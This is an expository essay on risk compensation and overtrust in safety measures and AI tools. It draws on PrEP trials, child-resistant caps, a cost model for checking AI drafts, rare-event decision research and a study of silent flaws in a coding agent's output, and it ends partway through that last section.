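Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid infection. A user who stays uninfected cannot tell whether the drug worked or whether they were never exposed to the virus. A mistaken belief about the pill can therefore last much longer than one about sunscreen, which a sunburn can correct.

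The iPrEx trial enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries between 2007 and 2009. Half received a daily PrEP tablet and half a placebo, without knowing which. The drug reduced HIV infections by 44 percent overall, and by 92 percent among participants who had detectable amounts of it in their blood.

*Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) explains why comparing the two groups in a blinded trial like this cannot measure compensation. Suppose the drug prevents a share e of infections when behavior does not change, and taking a pill that might be the drug multiplies people's exposure to HIV by k. Participants in both groups have the same beliefs, so k is the same for both. Relative to what would have happened without the trial, the infection rate is k in the placebo group and k(1 − e) in the drug group. Dividing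 the drug group's rate by the placebo group's gives 1 − e, whatever the value of k. Researchers use placebos partly to isolate what the drug does to the body, which in Evans's terms is the engineering effect.

In ordinary use, people know that they are taking the drug, and people without it know that they are not. The ratio of infection rates is then k(1 − e), which includes compensation. With the same symbols, Evans's response parameter is:

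f = −(k − 1)(1 − e) / e

The same change in behavior therefore matters much less when the protection is strong. If users double their exposure while taking a drug that prevents 44 percent of infections, f is about −1.3 and infections rise by 12 percent. If the drug prevents 92 percent, f is about −0.09 and infections still fall by 84 percent. Users of the stronger drug would have to increase their exposure more than twelvefold to cancel its benefit.

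In the blinded trial reported in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013), interviewers asked participants after 12 weeks which pill they thought they were taking. Of those who answered, 553 thought they had the drug, 223 thought they had the placebo and 1,429 did not know. People given the drug were no more likely to think they had it than people given the placebo, so the researchers could compare participants by belief with real protection roughly equal across the groups.

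Among participants who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, those who thought they had the drug were no more likely to report it during the trial than those who thought they had the placebo. The risk ratio was 0.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4, so belief might have reduced the behavior or increased it by as much as 40 percent. Syphilis infections fell in both treatment groups during the trial, which supports participants' reports that they were having safer sex.

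But participants who thought they had the drug had already had more partners in the three months before the trial, an average of 12.8 against 7.7. A researcher who looked only at behavior during the trial might have concluded that believing they had the drug made people less careful. Marcus and colleagues suggested instead that people with more partners told themselves they had the drug to feel less anxious.

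Some people in the placebo group wrongly believed they had the drug, a group the sunscreen trial lacked. They became infected with HIV at 0.8 times the rate of those who correctly believed they had the placebo. The interval ran from 0.4 to 1.8, so their rate could also have been much higher.

Participants in the trial were also less confident of their protection than clinic patients would be. Someone who is 70 percent sure of having the drug, and thinks it prevents half of infections, should expect a 35 percent lower risk. Patients who know they are taking an effective drug may expect a reduction of more than 90 percent. Only a third of the iPrEx participants who thought they had the drug rated its effectiveness above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Dunn and Glidden point out that nobody yet knew how well it worked. Participants also received monthly counseling, which could have hidden some risk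 compensation.

### What happens when people know they have the drug

In open-label studies, participants know what they are taking. The most informative one that Dunn and Glidden discuss is PROUD, which randomly assigned 275 people to start PrEP at once and 269 to start a year later. Excluding people who already had HIV when they joined, 3 people in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group became infected, a reduction of 86 percent. This figure includes the effects of any compensation. Since no drug could prevent more than 100 percent of infections, compensation offset at most about a seventh of the drug's benefit on this estimate.

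The PROUD data on behavior are less clear. The group given PrEP immediately and the group given it later had similar numbers of partners, but there was weak evidence that more people in the immediate group had receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners. In the immediate group, 57 percent caught a bacterial sexually transmitted infection, compared with 50 percent in the deferred group, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how often people were tested. A study that followed participants from iPrEx and two other trials offered them PrEP openly and found that risky sex declined to a similar extent among those who accepted and those who refused. But people chose whether to accept, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

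Blinded and open-label studies give different results overall. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* (Giguère, Béhanzin and colleagues, 2019) describes one review of 18 studies, mostly randomized trials in which participants knew they might have a placebo. The review found no link between PrEP and sexual risk-taking. Another review covered 16 open-label studies of men who have sex with men, most of which found more sex without condoms. People may need to be confident in a protection before they respond to it. The reviews also covered different populations, which could explain part of the difference.

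Giguère and colleagues gave PrEP to 255 sex workers in Benin, who knew what they were taking, and compared the women's reports of unprotected sex with laboratory tests for traces of semen. The share reporting unprotected sex in the previous two weeks fell from 53 to 27 percent over two years, but the tests showed no clear change, so interviews alone would have shown an improvement that probably did not happen. Women may have become less willing to admit to unprotected sex, or the fewer than half who completed the study may have differed from those who left.

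The tests showed no increase in unprotected sex either, even though 81 percent of the women had said at the start that a person on PrEP had a low risk of HIV. Giguère and colleagues thought two of Hedlund's conditions, a felt effect and a motive, might have been missing. Most of the women also used no hormonal contraception, so they may have kept using condoms to avoid pregnancy.

Condoms protect against gonorrhea and syphilis as well as HIV, while PrEP protects only against HIV. People who stop using condoms because of PrEP may therefore have a lower risk of HIV but a higher risk of other infections. Evans's formula would leave out this added risk if HIV were the only harm included.

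### Sham AI

Researchers can safely give people false confidence when little is at stake. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles, either with no help or with an AI system that supposedly adapted the interface to support them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally difficult in both conditions. Across two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, people who believed they had AI support expected to perform better.

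They still expected this after they had finished the puzzles. Their results gave them no reason to change their minds, because they could not see how many puzzles they would have solved without the AI. Sunbathers with a weak sunscreen, by contrast, would have found out by the next day that it was weak.

Warnings may not correct the belief either. *AI enhances our performance* (2023), another sham-AI study, found that the placebo effect persisted even when the researchers described the AI negatively. This suggests that people already have high expectations of AI before they are given a description.

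*The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa et al., 2023) came closer to testing compensation, which requires that people take less care and not just that they expect to do better. It found that people took more risks when they expected technology to enhance their thinking. Belief can therefore change behavior even when the protection stays the same, as Evans supposed in his thought experiment about the two cars. But taking risks in a laboratory task is very different from failing to check a system's work, and none of these experiments gave participants an AI whose errors they could have caught.

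### Child-resistant caps

In 1972, the US Food and Drug Administration required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The caps did protect children, but parents may have overestimated how much. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with the caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He called this a lulling effect, in which a technical solution makes people feel they no longer need to be careful.

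Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reprints the main figures from Viscusi's 1984 study. In 1971, painkillers poisoned about 1.1 of every 1,000 children under five, and by 1980 the rate had risen to 1.5. After allowing for higher sales, Viscusi could not explain 47 percent of this increase, or about 0.2 poisonings per 1,000 children. He attributed this unexplained part to safety caps and estimated that they caused 3,500 additional poisonings a year, which Wichita Liberty wrongly describes as deaths.

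Parents could have become less careful for several reasons, only some of which involve a mistaken belief. A parent who thinks a cap is childproof may leave the bottle on a low shelf. A parent who finds the cap hard to open may leave it off, knowing that this is dangerous. Parents may also stop locking a cabinet that holds aspirin, other painkillers and cleaning products, because locking it seems less worth the trouble once the aspirin has a safety cap. This leaves the other products within reach. Viscusi thought fully rational decisions were unlikely to produce such a large effect and that parents had probably been lulled.

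A more recent study, reported by CNN (2020), examined 4,496 calls to five poison centers in Arizona, Florida and Georgia. In more than half of the cases in which children under five had swallowed prescription pills, an adult had already removed the pills from their child-resistant packaging. Adults often did this because the containers were hard to open, so they were giving up the protection rather than trusting it too much.

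Other estimates contradict Viscusi's conclusion that the caps did more harm than good. In 1987, CDC, the US public health agency, cited an analysis that credited the packaging law with preventing 86,000 poisonings between 1974 and 1981. The evidence on deaths is stronger. Consumer Product Safety Commission staff estimate in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that the caps on aspirin and prescription medicines saved about 700 children, after allowing for changes in how much medicine people used and for the general decline in accidental deaths among children. For aspirin alone, *The Effectiveness of Child-Resistant Packaging for Aspirin* (Rodgers, 2002) attributes a 34 percent fall in the child death rate to the packaging.

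Some of these findings could be true together. A cap that slows a child down might not prevent a poisoning, but the child might swallow two tablets instead of twenty. Deaths would then fall even if the number of poisonings did not. The estimate of 86,000 prevented poisonings is harder to reconcile with Viscusi's results, because both concern the same kind of harm.

The caps very probably saved lives, but the evidence that they made parents careless is much weaker. Viscusi inferred the lulling effect from an increase that his model could not explain, and he acknowledged that he could not separate the caps' effect from other changes in behavior during the 1970s. To test for the lulling effect directly, researchers would have had to ask parents how well they thought the caps worked and then check where they kept the bottles.

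## How much checking a believed error rate calls for

A parent who stops locking the medicine cabinet may be making a mistake or a reasonable trade, depending on how much care the parent's belief about safety justifies. For a person who checks an AI system's work, a simple model gives the amount of checking that a believed error rate justifies.

Suppose a system has written a draft, and the user believes it contains an error with probability b. The user checks it for T minutes at a cost of c per minute, and an error that escapes costs L. If there is an error, each moment of checking is as likely to find it as the last, at a rate k. The chance that the error survives T minutes of checking is then e^(−kT). With k = 0.2 per minute, for example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, and about 14 percent of errors survive ten minutes. The user expects a total cost of

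cT + bLe^(−kT)

One more minute of checking adds c to the first term and takes about kbLe^(−kT) off the second. Checking is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger than c, so the user should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

T = (1/k) ln(bkL/c)

This applies only if b is greater than c/(kL). Below that threshold, even the first minute of checking loses more than it saves, so the user does best not to check at all.

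In other words, the user keeps checking until the believed chance of an escaped error has fallen to c/(kL), however high it was at the start. An unreliable system takes longer to reach that point, but the point is the same. The user's belief determines the checking time, while the actual error rate p determines how many errors there are to find. The share of drafts with an escaped error is therefore

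pe^(−kT) = (p/b) × c/(kL)

As long as users do some checking, the number of errors they miss depends on the ratio of the actual error rate to the rate they believe, not on reliability itself. If their belief is accurate, the ratio is 1, so they miss as many errors with a more reliable system as with a less reliable one.

### Noticed, unnoticed and imagined improvements

Suppose the user's time costs $1 a minute, k is 0.2 and an escaped error costs $500. The threshold c/(kL) is then 1 percent. The total cost in the table is the cost of checking plus the average loss from escaped errors.

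| | Actual error rate, p | Believed error rate, b | Minutes of checking | Drafts with an escaped error | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any improvement | 10% | 10% | 11.5 | 1% | $16.5 |
| Improvement that the user notices | 2% | 2% | 3.5 | 1% | $8.5 |
| Improvement that the user does not notice | 2% | 10% | 11.5 | 0.2% | $12.5 |
| Imagined improvement | 10% | 2% | 3.5 | 5% | $28.5 |
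| System too reliable to be worth checking | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | $2.5 |

When the user notices that the error rate has fallen from 10 to 2 percent, they check less, and as many errors escape as before. Evans's f is −1 because escaped errors would have fallen by 80 percent with the old amount of checking but did not fall at all. A researcher who counted only escaped errors would conclude that the improvement had achieved nothing, but the total cost has fallen by almost half, entirely because the user spends less time checking.

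A user who misses the improvement lets through the fewest errors of anyone in the table, but spends eight unnecessary minutes on each draft. This costs $4 more than an accurate belief would. Imagining an improvement costs $12 more than an accurate belief, because the user saves $8 of time but loses $20 through extra escaped errors.

Once the error rate is below 1 percent, a calibrated user no longer checks at all. Halving the error rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent halves the number of escaped errors, and f is 0. In this example, a system that improves steadily from a 10 percent error rate first saves its user time, and starts to reduce escaped errors only when its error rate falls below 1 percent.

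### Predictions and a test on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same model to examine how much time AI really saves. It adds a term for repairing the errors that the user finds, which raises the threshold slightly. The mathematics comes from search theory, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, until he cut his throat and spent two minutes bandaging it.

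The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that checking finds errors at a constant rate, and that repairs always work. It also assumes that users minimize the total cost, including any part that falls on others, and decide in advance how long to check.

Lijo draws four predictions from it. Checking time should fall with the logarithm of the error rate, so going from 10 percent errors to 1 percent saves as much time as going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, provided the stakes justify checking at all of these rates. Among calibrated users who still check, better systems should not reduce escaped errors. Making work easier to check, for example by showing its sources, should reduce both escaped errors and total cost. In the example above, doubling k at an error rate of 10 percent would halve escaped errors and lower the total cost from $16.50 to $10. Finally, overtrust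 should make work faster but worse.

The model also gives the price of a wrong belief. If m is p divided by b, and the user would do some checking under either the true or the false belief, the extra cost per draft is

(c/k)(m − 1 − ln m)

With the numbers above, this is $12 when the user thinks errors are five times rarer than they are, and $4 when the user thinks they are five times more common. The gap widens as the user's estimate gets further from the true rate, so a user who is unsure of the error rate is better off guessing high.

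Lijo tested the predictions about checking time and overtrust on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another model. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' original filings, and nine lookups covered every line. Under its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line therefore came to 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts had an error.

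When the prompt gave the true error rate, the average number of lookups rose roughly with the logarithm of that rate, as the model predicted. But almost no single review fit the model, because 96 percent of the 120 reviews included either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 percent, three in four reviews included no lookups, and at 10 percent or higher, every review included all nine.

The result for overtrust was clearer. The drafts contained an error 30 percent of the time. When the prompt gave the rate as 3 percent, the reviewer made no lookups on 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. None did when the prompt gave the true rate. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. With an added instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified,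 17.5 percent of briefs were still wrong. The reviewer corrected the planted error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the escaped errors came from checking less.

Lijo acknowledges that a reviewer with prices in its prompt may simply be doing the calculation it was given, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It also could not test whether escaped errors stay constant as systems improve, because a full check of nine lookups always found the error.

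For people, Lijo points to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60 percent got it right. The time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer could be corrected in less than about 47 minutes. Consultants who overtrusted GPT-4 would get these results, but so would consultants who knew exactly how bad it was at the task and had little to lose from a wrong answer.

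### Whether people respond to costs and stakes

There is better evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort and when more is at stake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In hard mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI explained them. Clearer explanations helped more. In the experiment that varied payment, which had 114 participants, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

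In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to detect a familiar object in cluttered scenes, and varied how often the object was present and what people gained or lost by their answers. People detected a smaller share of the objects when the objects were rarer. Koch and Perona concluded that people maximize their expected reward, once we account for their not valuing rewards in proportion to size. That adjustment makes the theory easier to fit to the data.

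Of the chatbot users surveyed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 percent said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check answers. People may check less than they say.

These studies support the direction of the model's effects. They do not show that anyone checks for the right number of minutes.

### Compensation as a sensible choice

If people do respond in this way, compensation is not in itself a mistake. Noland (2013) argues in *From theory to practice in road safety policy* that if drivers use part of a safety gain to travel faster or more often, an assessment of the safety measure should count the extra mobility as a benefit. One of his examples is air travel. At the accident rates of the 1950s, today's air traffic would produce about one major crash a week, and many people would fly less. People now fly more because flying is safer, and few would call that a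 failure of aviation safety.

By the same reasoning, the eight minutes that a calibrated user saves on each draft are a benefit, even though no fewer errors escape. But this argument assumes that people's beliefs are accurate. Noland notes that drivers misjudge both how dangerous speed is and how much time it saves, so they might choose differently if they knew the facts.

### When someone else bears the loss

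The argument also assumes that the person who saves effort by checking less bears the loss from errors. Suppose the user bears only $100 of the $500 loss, and customers bear the rest. The user's threshold rises from 1 to 5 percent. With an actual and believed error rate of 10 percent, the user now checks for 3.5 minutes and lets through errors in 5 percent of drafts. The user with the imagined improvement did the same, and the total cost to everyone is again $28.50. An observer couldn't tell from their checking which user overtrusts the system and which knows the error rate but bears only a fifth of the loss, yet correcting beliefs would help only with the first.

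A more reliable system still helps the customers in this example. When the error rate falls to 2 percent, the user stops checking altogether, but errors escape in 2 percent of drafts instead of 5. Customers could be worse off if the user also took on more work, like the user in the earlier example who gave an improved system twice as many tasks.

Other people are also worse off when a technology protects only its user. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, distinguish devices that make a crash less harmful to the driver, such as airbags, from those that make crashes less likely. In their model, as in Peltzman's, drivers with better airbags take less care. The added danger to people outside the car would justify a tax on the device. The equivalent for checking would be insurance that reduced the user's loss from each missed error from $500 to $250.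 At an error rate of 10 percent, the user would check for 8 minutes instead of 11.5 and miss twice as many errors.

A device that makes crashes less likely could make drivers either more or less careful. Lane warnings may let a tired driver pay less attention, whereas better brakes may make attention more useful, since an alert driver can do more with them. Hoy and colleagues would subsidize such a device if its owners end up causing fewer crashes and tax it if they cause more. According to Hoy and Polborn's *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (2014), drivers generally spend too much on reducing their own losses when there is no intervention. In *On the consequences of behavioural adaptations in the cost-benefits analysis*, Gossner and Picard work out how to value road improvements when crashes cause other people financial losses as well as injuries.

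Hoy and colleagues looked for these effects in Taiwanese insurance claims for injuries to third parties, following 17,002 people who changed cars between 2011 and 2012. People who moved to a car with poorer airbags were less likely to go from no claim to a claim, as the theory predicts, but people who moved to better airbags showed no significant change in the other direction. The first finding is fragile because it rests on roughly ten expected claims. Only about 5.5 percent of the group, or some 940 people, moved to poorer airbags, and about 1 percent of drivers in the full data made a claim in a year.

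In a workplace, the employer often bears most of the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, accept an AI system's result unchecked, or check that result. In the paper's main example, the employee succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, and succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer.

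For example, an employee might be unable to spot the AI's errors and need 1.5 units of effort to do the task by hand. If the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time, using it saves the employee that effort but loses them 1.4 units from lower success, so they are slightly better off using it. The employer loses 2.6 units from the lower success and recovers less than half a unit from the effort saved. If the AI succeeded only 60 percent of the time, the employee would keep working by hand. Improving the AI from 60 to 65 percent therefore lowers the success rate of the work from 75 to 65 percent, even though nobody has misjudged anything.

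In a model by Huang and colleagues, employees who are good at checking produce better work with AI, while those who are bad at it can produce worse work. Overestimating the AI widens the range of cases in which quality falls. The researchers illustrate the model with data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone and 15 with the AI's help, but took about a third less time when using the AI. The difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, and the researchers do not present it as a test of the model.

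### Where the result holds only roughly

The prediction that escaped errors stay constant assumes that k is constant. Real checkers often find the easy errors first, so each further minute finds less. The user of a better system then stops earlier, while checking is still productive, and fewer errors escape than with a worse system. More errors can escape when a checker needs several minutes to understand the work before finding anything. Lijo simulated both cases and found that escaped errors were not constant in either, but overtrust still never made the work slower or more accurate.

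The result changes slightly if the user stops checking at the first error found. Using a threshold of 0.85 percent, Lijo calculated that errors go uncaught in 0.60 percent of drafts when 30 percent start with an error, and in 0.84 percent when 2 percent do. The better system lets slightly more through because the user stops checking a clean-looking draft once the chance of a hidden error falls to 0.85 percent, and a better system produces more clean-looking drafts.

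A larger problem is that k may fall as a system improves. *No stone unturned* cites research finding that people who search for rare things examine each item more quickly and are more likely to miss what they are looking for. This matters in practice because well under 1 percent of cancer screenings and airport bag checks contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). The errors that remain in a good system may also be harder to see. If k halved from 0.2 to 0.1 while the error rate fell from 10 to 2 percent, the threshold would rise to 2 percent. A calibrated user would stop checking, and twice as many errors would escape as before the improvement.

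The model also assumes that the user knows L, the cost of an error. Only the product of b and L affects the checking time, so a user who thinks an error costs $100 when it costs $500 checks as little as one who thinks the error rate is a fifth of the true rate. In many jobs nobody knows L, because most errors do no damage and a few do a great deal.

Errors may not be independent either. A system that misreads one company's accounts may make the same mistake in a hundred drafts. Catching the mistake in one draft then exposes it in the rest, but the loss from missing it is multiplied. The model leaves this out because it calculates the value of each draft separately.

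It also treats every draft as equally likely to be wrong, whereas a sensible user would spend more time on the doubtful ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. This may be because the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance.

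Finally, the model assumes that users optimize, which requires an estimate of the error rate. That estimate is hardest to get near the threshold, where users decide whether to check at all. Lijo calculates that a user who wants to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent must thoroughly check about 300 drafts in a row without finding an error.

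## What people learn when failures are rare or hidden

If a system is wrong with probability p on each use and its errors are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. A system with a 1 percent error rate has a 61 percent chance of completing 50 uses without an error, and a system with a 0.1 percent error rate has a 95 percent chance. Fifty good results are therefore weak evidence about which of the two systems a person is using, even though one makes ten times as many errors as the other.

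A user needs 299 uses in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that a system's error rate is below 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent error rate would produce a run that long less than 5 percent of the time. For 0.1 percent, the user needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate closely approximates both numbers. Someone who uses a system ten times each working day would need six weeks for the first run and more than a year for the second. By then the developer may have replaced the system, and the user would have to start again.

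These numbers assume that the user notices every error. People usually notice a crash or a failed test, but a silent failure looks like success unless someone checks for it. If a user notices only a fifth of errors, a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time will seem to be wrong 1 percent of the time. The user then has a 61 percent chance of noticing no errors in 50 uses, although the chance that there were none is only 8 percent. To rule out a true error rate of 1 percent, the user would need about 1,500 apparently good results in a row instead of 300.

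More experience does not solve this problem. After 10,000 uses, the user will have a precise estimate of the error rate, but it will still be only a fifth of the true rate. A user who knew what share of errors they noticed could correct the estimate, but to learn that share they would have to check some of the work much more thoroughly than usual.

### How trust and checking feed each other

People who think a system is reliable check it less, so they notice a smaller share of its errors. They then conclude that the system is better than they thought and check even less.

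In the checking model from the previous section, with the same numbers, checking is worthwhile only if the user believes the error rate is above 1 percent. Suppose the actual rate is 3 percent and the user starts out believing that. Every few hundred drafts, the user revises their estimate to the share of drafts in which they found an error, forgetting that they must have missed some.

| Stage | Believed error rate | Minutes of checking | Share of errors caught | Drafts in which the user finds an error | Drafts with an escaped error |
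|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5.5 | 67% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.5 | 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.0 | 33% | 1% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

By the fourth stage the user has stopped checking, and three times as many errors go undetected as at the start, even though the system has not changed. The user is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because only checking reveals silent errors.

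The loop does much less damage when the system is bad. If θ is the threshold below which checking is not worthwhile, a user who believes the error rate is b misses a share θ/b of the errors, so their next estimate is

p(1 − θ/b)

The user's estimate can settle only if the actual error rate, p, is at least 4θ. With an actual rate of 10 percent, the estimate settles at 8.9 percent, and the user keeps checking for about 11 minutes. With an actual rate between 1 and 4 percent, the estimate falls until the user stops checking. This user is therefore most likely to become complacent about systems that are fairly good but still need checking.

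The user's initial estimate of the error rate also matters. Someone who first believes that the system with a 10 percent error rate is wrong only 2 percent of the time will find more errors than expected and become more careful. Someone whose initial estimate is 1.1 percent checks each draft for about half a minute, finds an error in 0.9 percent of them, and stops checking.

Outside evidence can stop the decline. If half of the errors the user missed in the 3 percent example later came back as complaints, the user's estimate would settle at about 2.4 percent. A user who allowed for missed errors would also avoid the decline, as long as they did some checking.

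### Decisions from experience

Even people who see every failure may respond too little to rare ones. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half read a description of each gamble, including its odds. The others had to discover the odds by clicking two buttons, one for each gamble. Each click showed them one outcome drawn at random, and they could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

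One of the problems resembles deciding whether to check. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64 percent of the students who read the odds, but by only 28 percent of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, while those who clicked chose as if rare events were less likely.

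Much of this came from looking at too few outcomes. The median student clicked only 15 times per problem, and 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of their clicks predicted 75 percent of their choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. Relying on recent outcomes further reduces the influence of rare events, since the last few outcomes seldom include one.

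*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports Fox and Hadar's suggestion that small samples could explain the whole difference between choices based on description and choices based on experience. If so, the students judged their evidence correctly but had too little of it, like the user with 50 good results.

An experiment on checking casts doubt on that as the full explanation. In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev (2022) asked 48 people to choose 100 times between accepting a product unchecked and checking it first. An unchecked product earned 2 points nine times out of ten and lost 11 points otherwise. A checked product earned 1 point nine times out of ten and lost 1 point otherwise. Nobody told the participants these odds, but after every trial they saw the result of both choices, so they learned about the rare loss even when they had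 avoided it.

The share of participants who checked fell from 71 percent on the first trial to 54 percent on the second and 23 percent on the third, and averaged 41 percent over all 100 trials. Checking was slightly better on average, at 0.8 points per trial against 0.7 for not checking, so participants lost very little by skipping it. In a companion experiment, which Roth and colleagues compare to reading text messages while driving, checking was slightly worse on average but better nine times out of ten, and participants did it 64 percent of the time. In both experiments, participants tended to choose the option that was usually better, even though the other option had a higher average payoff.

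Roth and colleagues explain this by assuming that people recall a few past experiences, typically between one and nine, and choose whichever option did better in them. If checking matters in 10 percent of cases, a person who recalls five cases has a 59 percent chance of recalling none in which it mattered. If it matters in 1 percent of cases, the chance is 95 percent. People who decide this way will check less as a system improves, even if they have no opinion about its error rate.

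They will also respond to costs differently from the user in the checking model. In a more complicated task, Roth and colleagues cut the cost of checking by 80 percent, which raised the checking rate from 18 to 27 percent. A small bonus for checking raised it to 60 percent. Both changes added the same amount to the average payoff, but the bonus made checking the best choice on three out of four trials, while the lower cost never made it the best choice.

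### Precautions that people give up

People can also stop using a safety device that they chose and paid for. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) describes a finding by Yechiam, Erev and Barron about car radios in Israel. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars there chose to pay more for a radio with a detachable front panel, which makes the radio less attractive to thieves. After two weeks, most of them had stopped detaching the panel.

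Two weeks without a theft gave these drivers almost no evidence about the risk, so they had little reason to change their estimate of it. They may simply have found the panel more of a nuisance than they expected. But the small-sample explanation also predicts this pattern, because detaching the panel was a bother every day and had not yet prevented anything.

Experience can therefore reduce care without making people believe that they are safer. Plonsky and colleagues cite evidence that workers often fail to use protective gear even when they overestimate the risk. In their own experiment, they told groups of four exactly what each option paid and how often. Even so, people chose a risky option 62 percent of the time. That option usually paid best but occasionally lost a lot, and on average it paid less than a safer one whatever the rest of the group did. Correcting someone's estimate of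 the error rate may not be enough to change their behavior.

The evidence is less clear when people make a single decision after looking at a sample of outcomes. Plonsky and colleagues note that people in that situation sometimes give extra weight to rare extreme outcomes. Checking an AI system's work day after day is closer to making repeated decisions, where people neglect rare events more consistently.

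In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020), participants ran a simulated computer system. They could give up points, 10 in one version, for an update that removed the risk of losing 100 points to a security failure. Participants who knew that automatic updates existed made fewer updates by hand, apparently compensating for the automatic protection, but this difference disappeared as participants gained experience.

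### Near misses

In a near miss, something goes wrong or easily could have, and only luck prevents harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to treat near misses as successes, even though they are evidence of danger and should make people more careful. They asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure.

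In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same failure data, and one group an extra paragraph about near misses. The riskier choice could be reasonable if surviving a hazard is evidence that the equipment is robust. But participants who felt safer had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so a change in that estimate does not seem to explain their choices. Like the workers without protective gear, they acted as if the danger were smaller than they would have said it was.

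The way people describe a near miss to themselves seems to affect how much risk they take afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

A user of an AI system has a near miss when they fail to catch an error but it does no harm, for example because nobody relied on the wrong figure in a report. Since most errors in many jobs do no damage, near misses could greatly outnumber harmful errors. A user who never discovers the error counts the output as another success. Even discovering it later may make the user less careful, if they remember mainly that nothing bad happened.

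### Silent errors in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) studied what people do when an AI agent's mistakes are hard to see. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work until it seemed to be doing well, then letting it work on its own. Another said they checked more after an AI system cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it."

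In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent flaw but still passed the basic checks that participants had to run. In the last two, the flaw was visible because the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

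Participants found and fixed the silent flaw in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). They readily noticed the visible flaws, which is unsurprising because they could not move on until the checks passed. The researchers report exact catch rates and confidence ratings only for the tasks with silent flaws.

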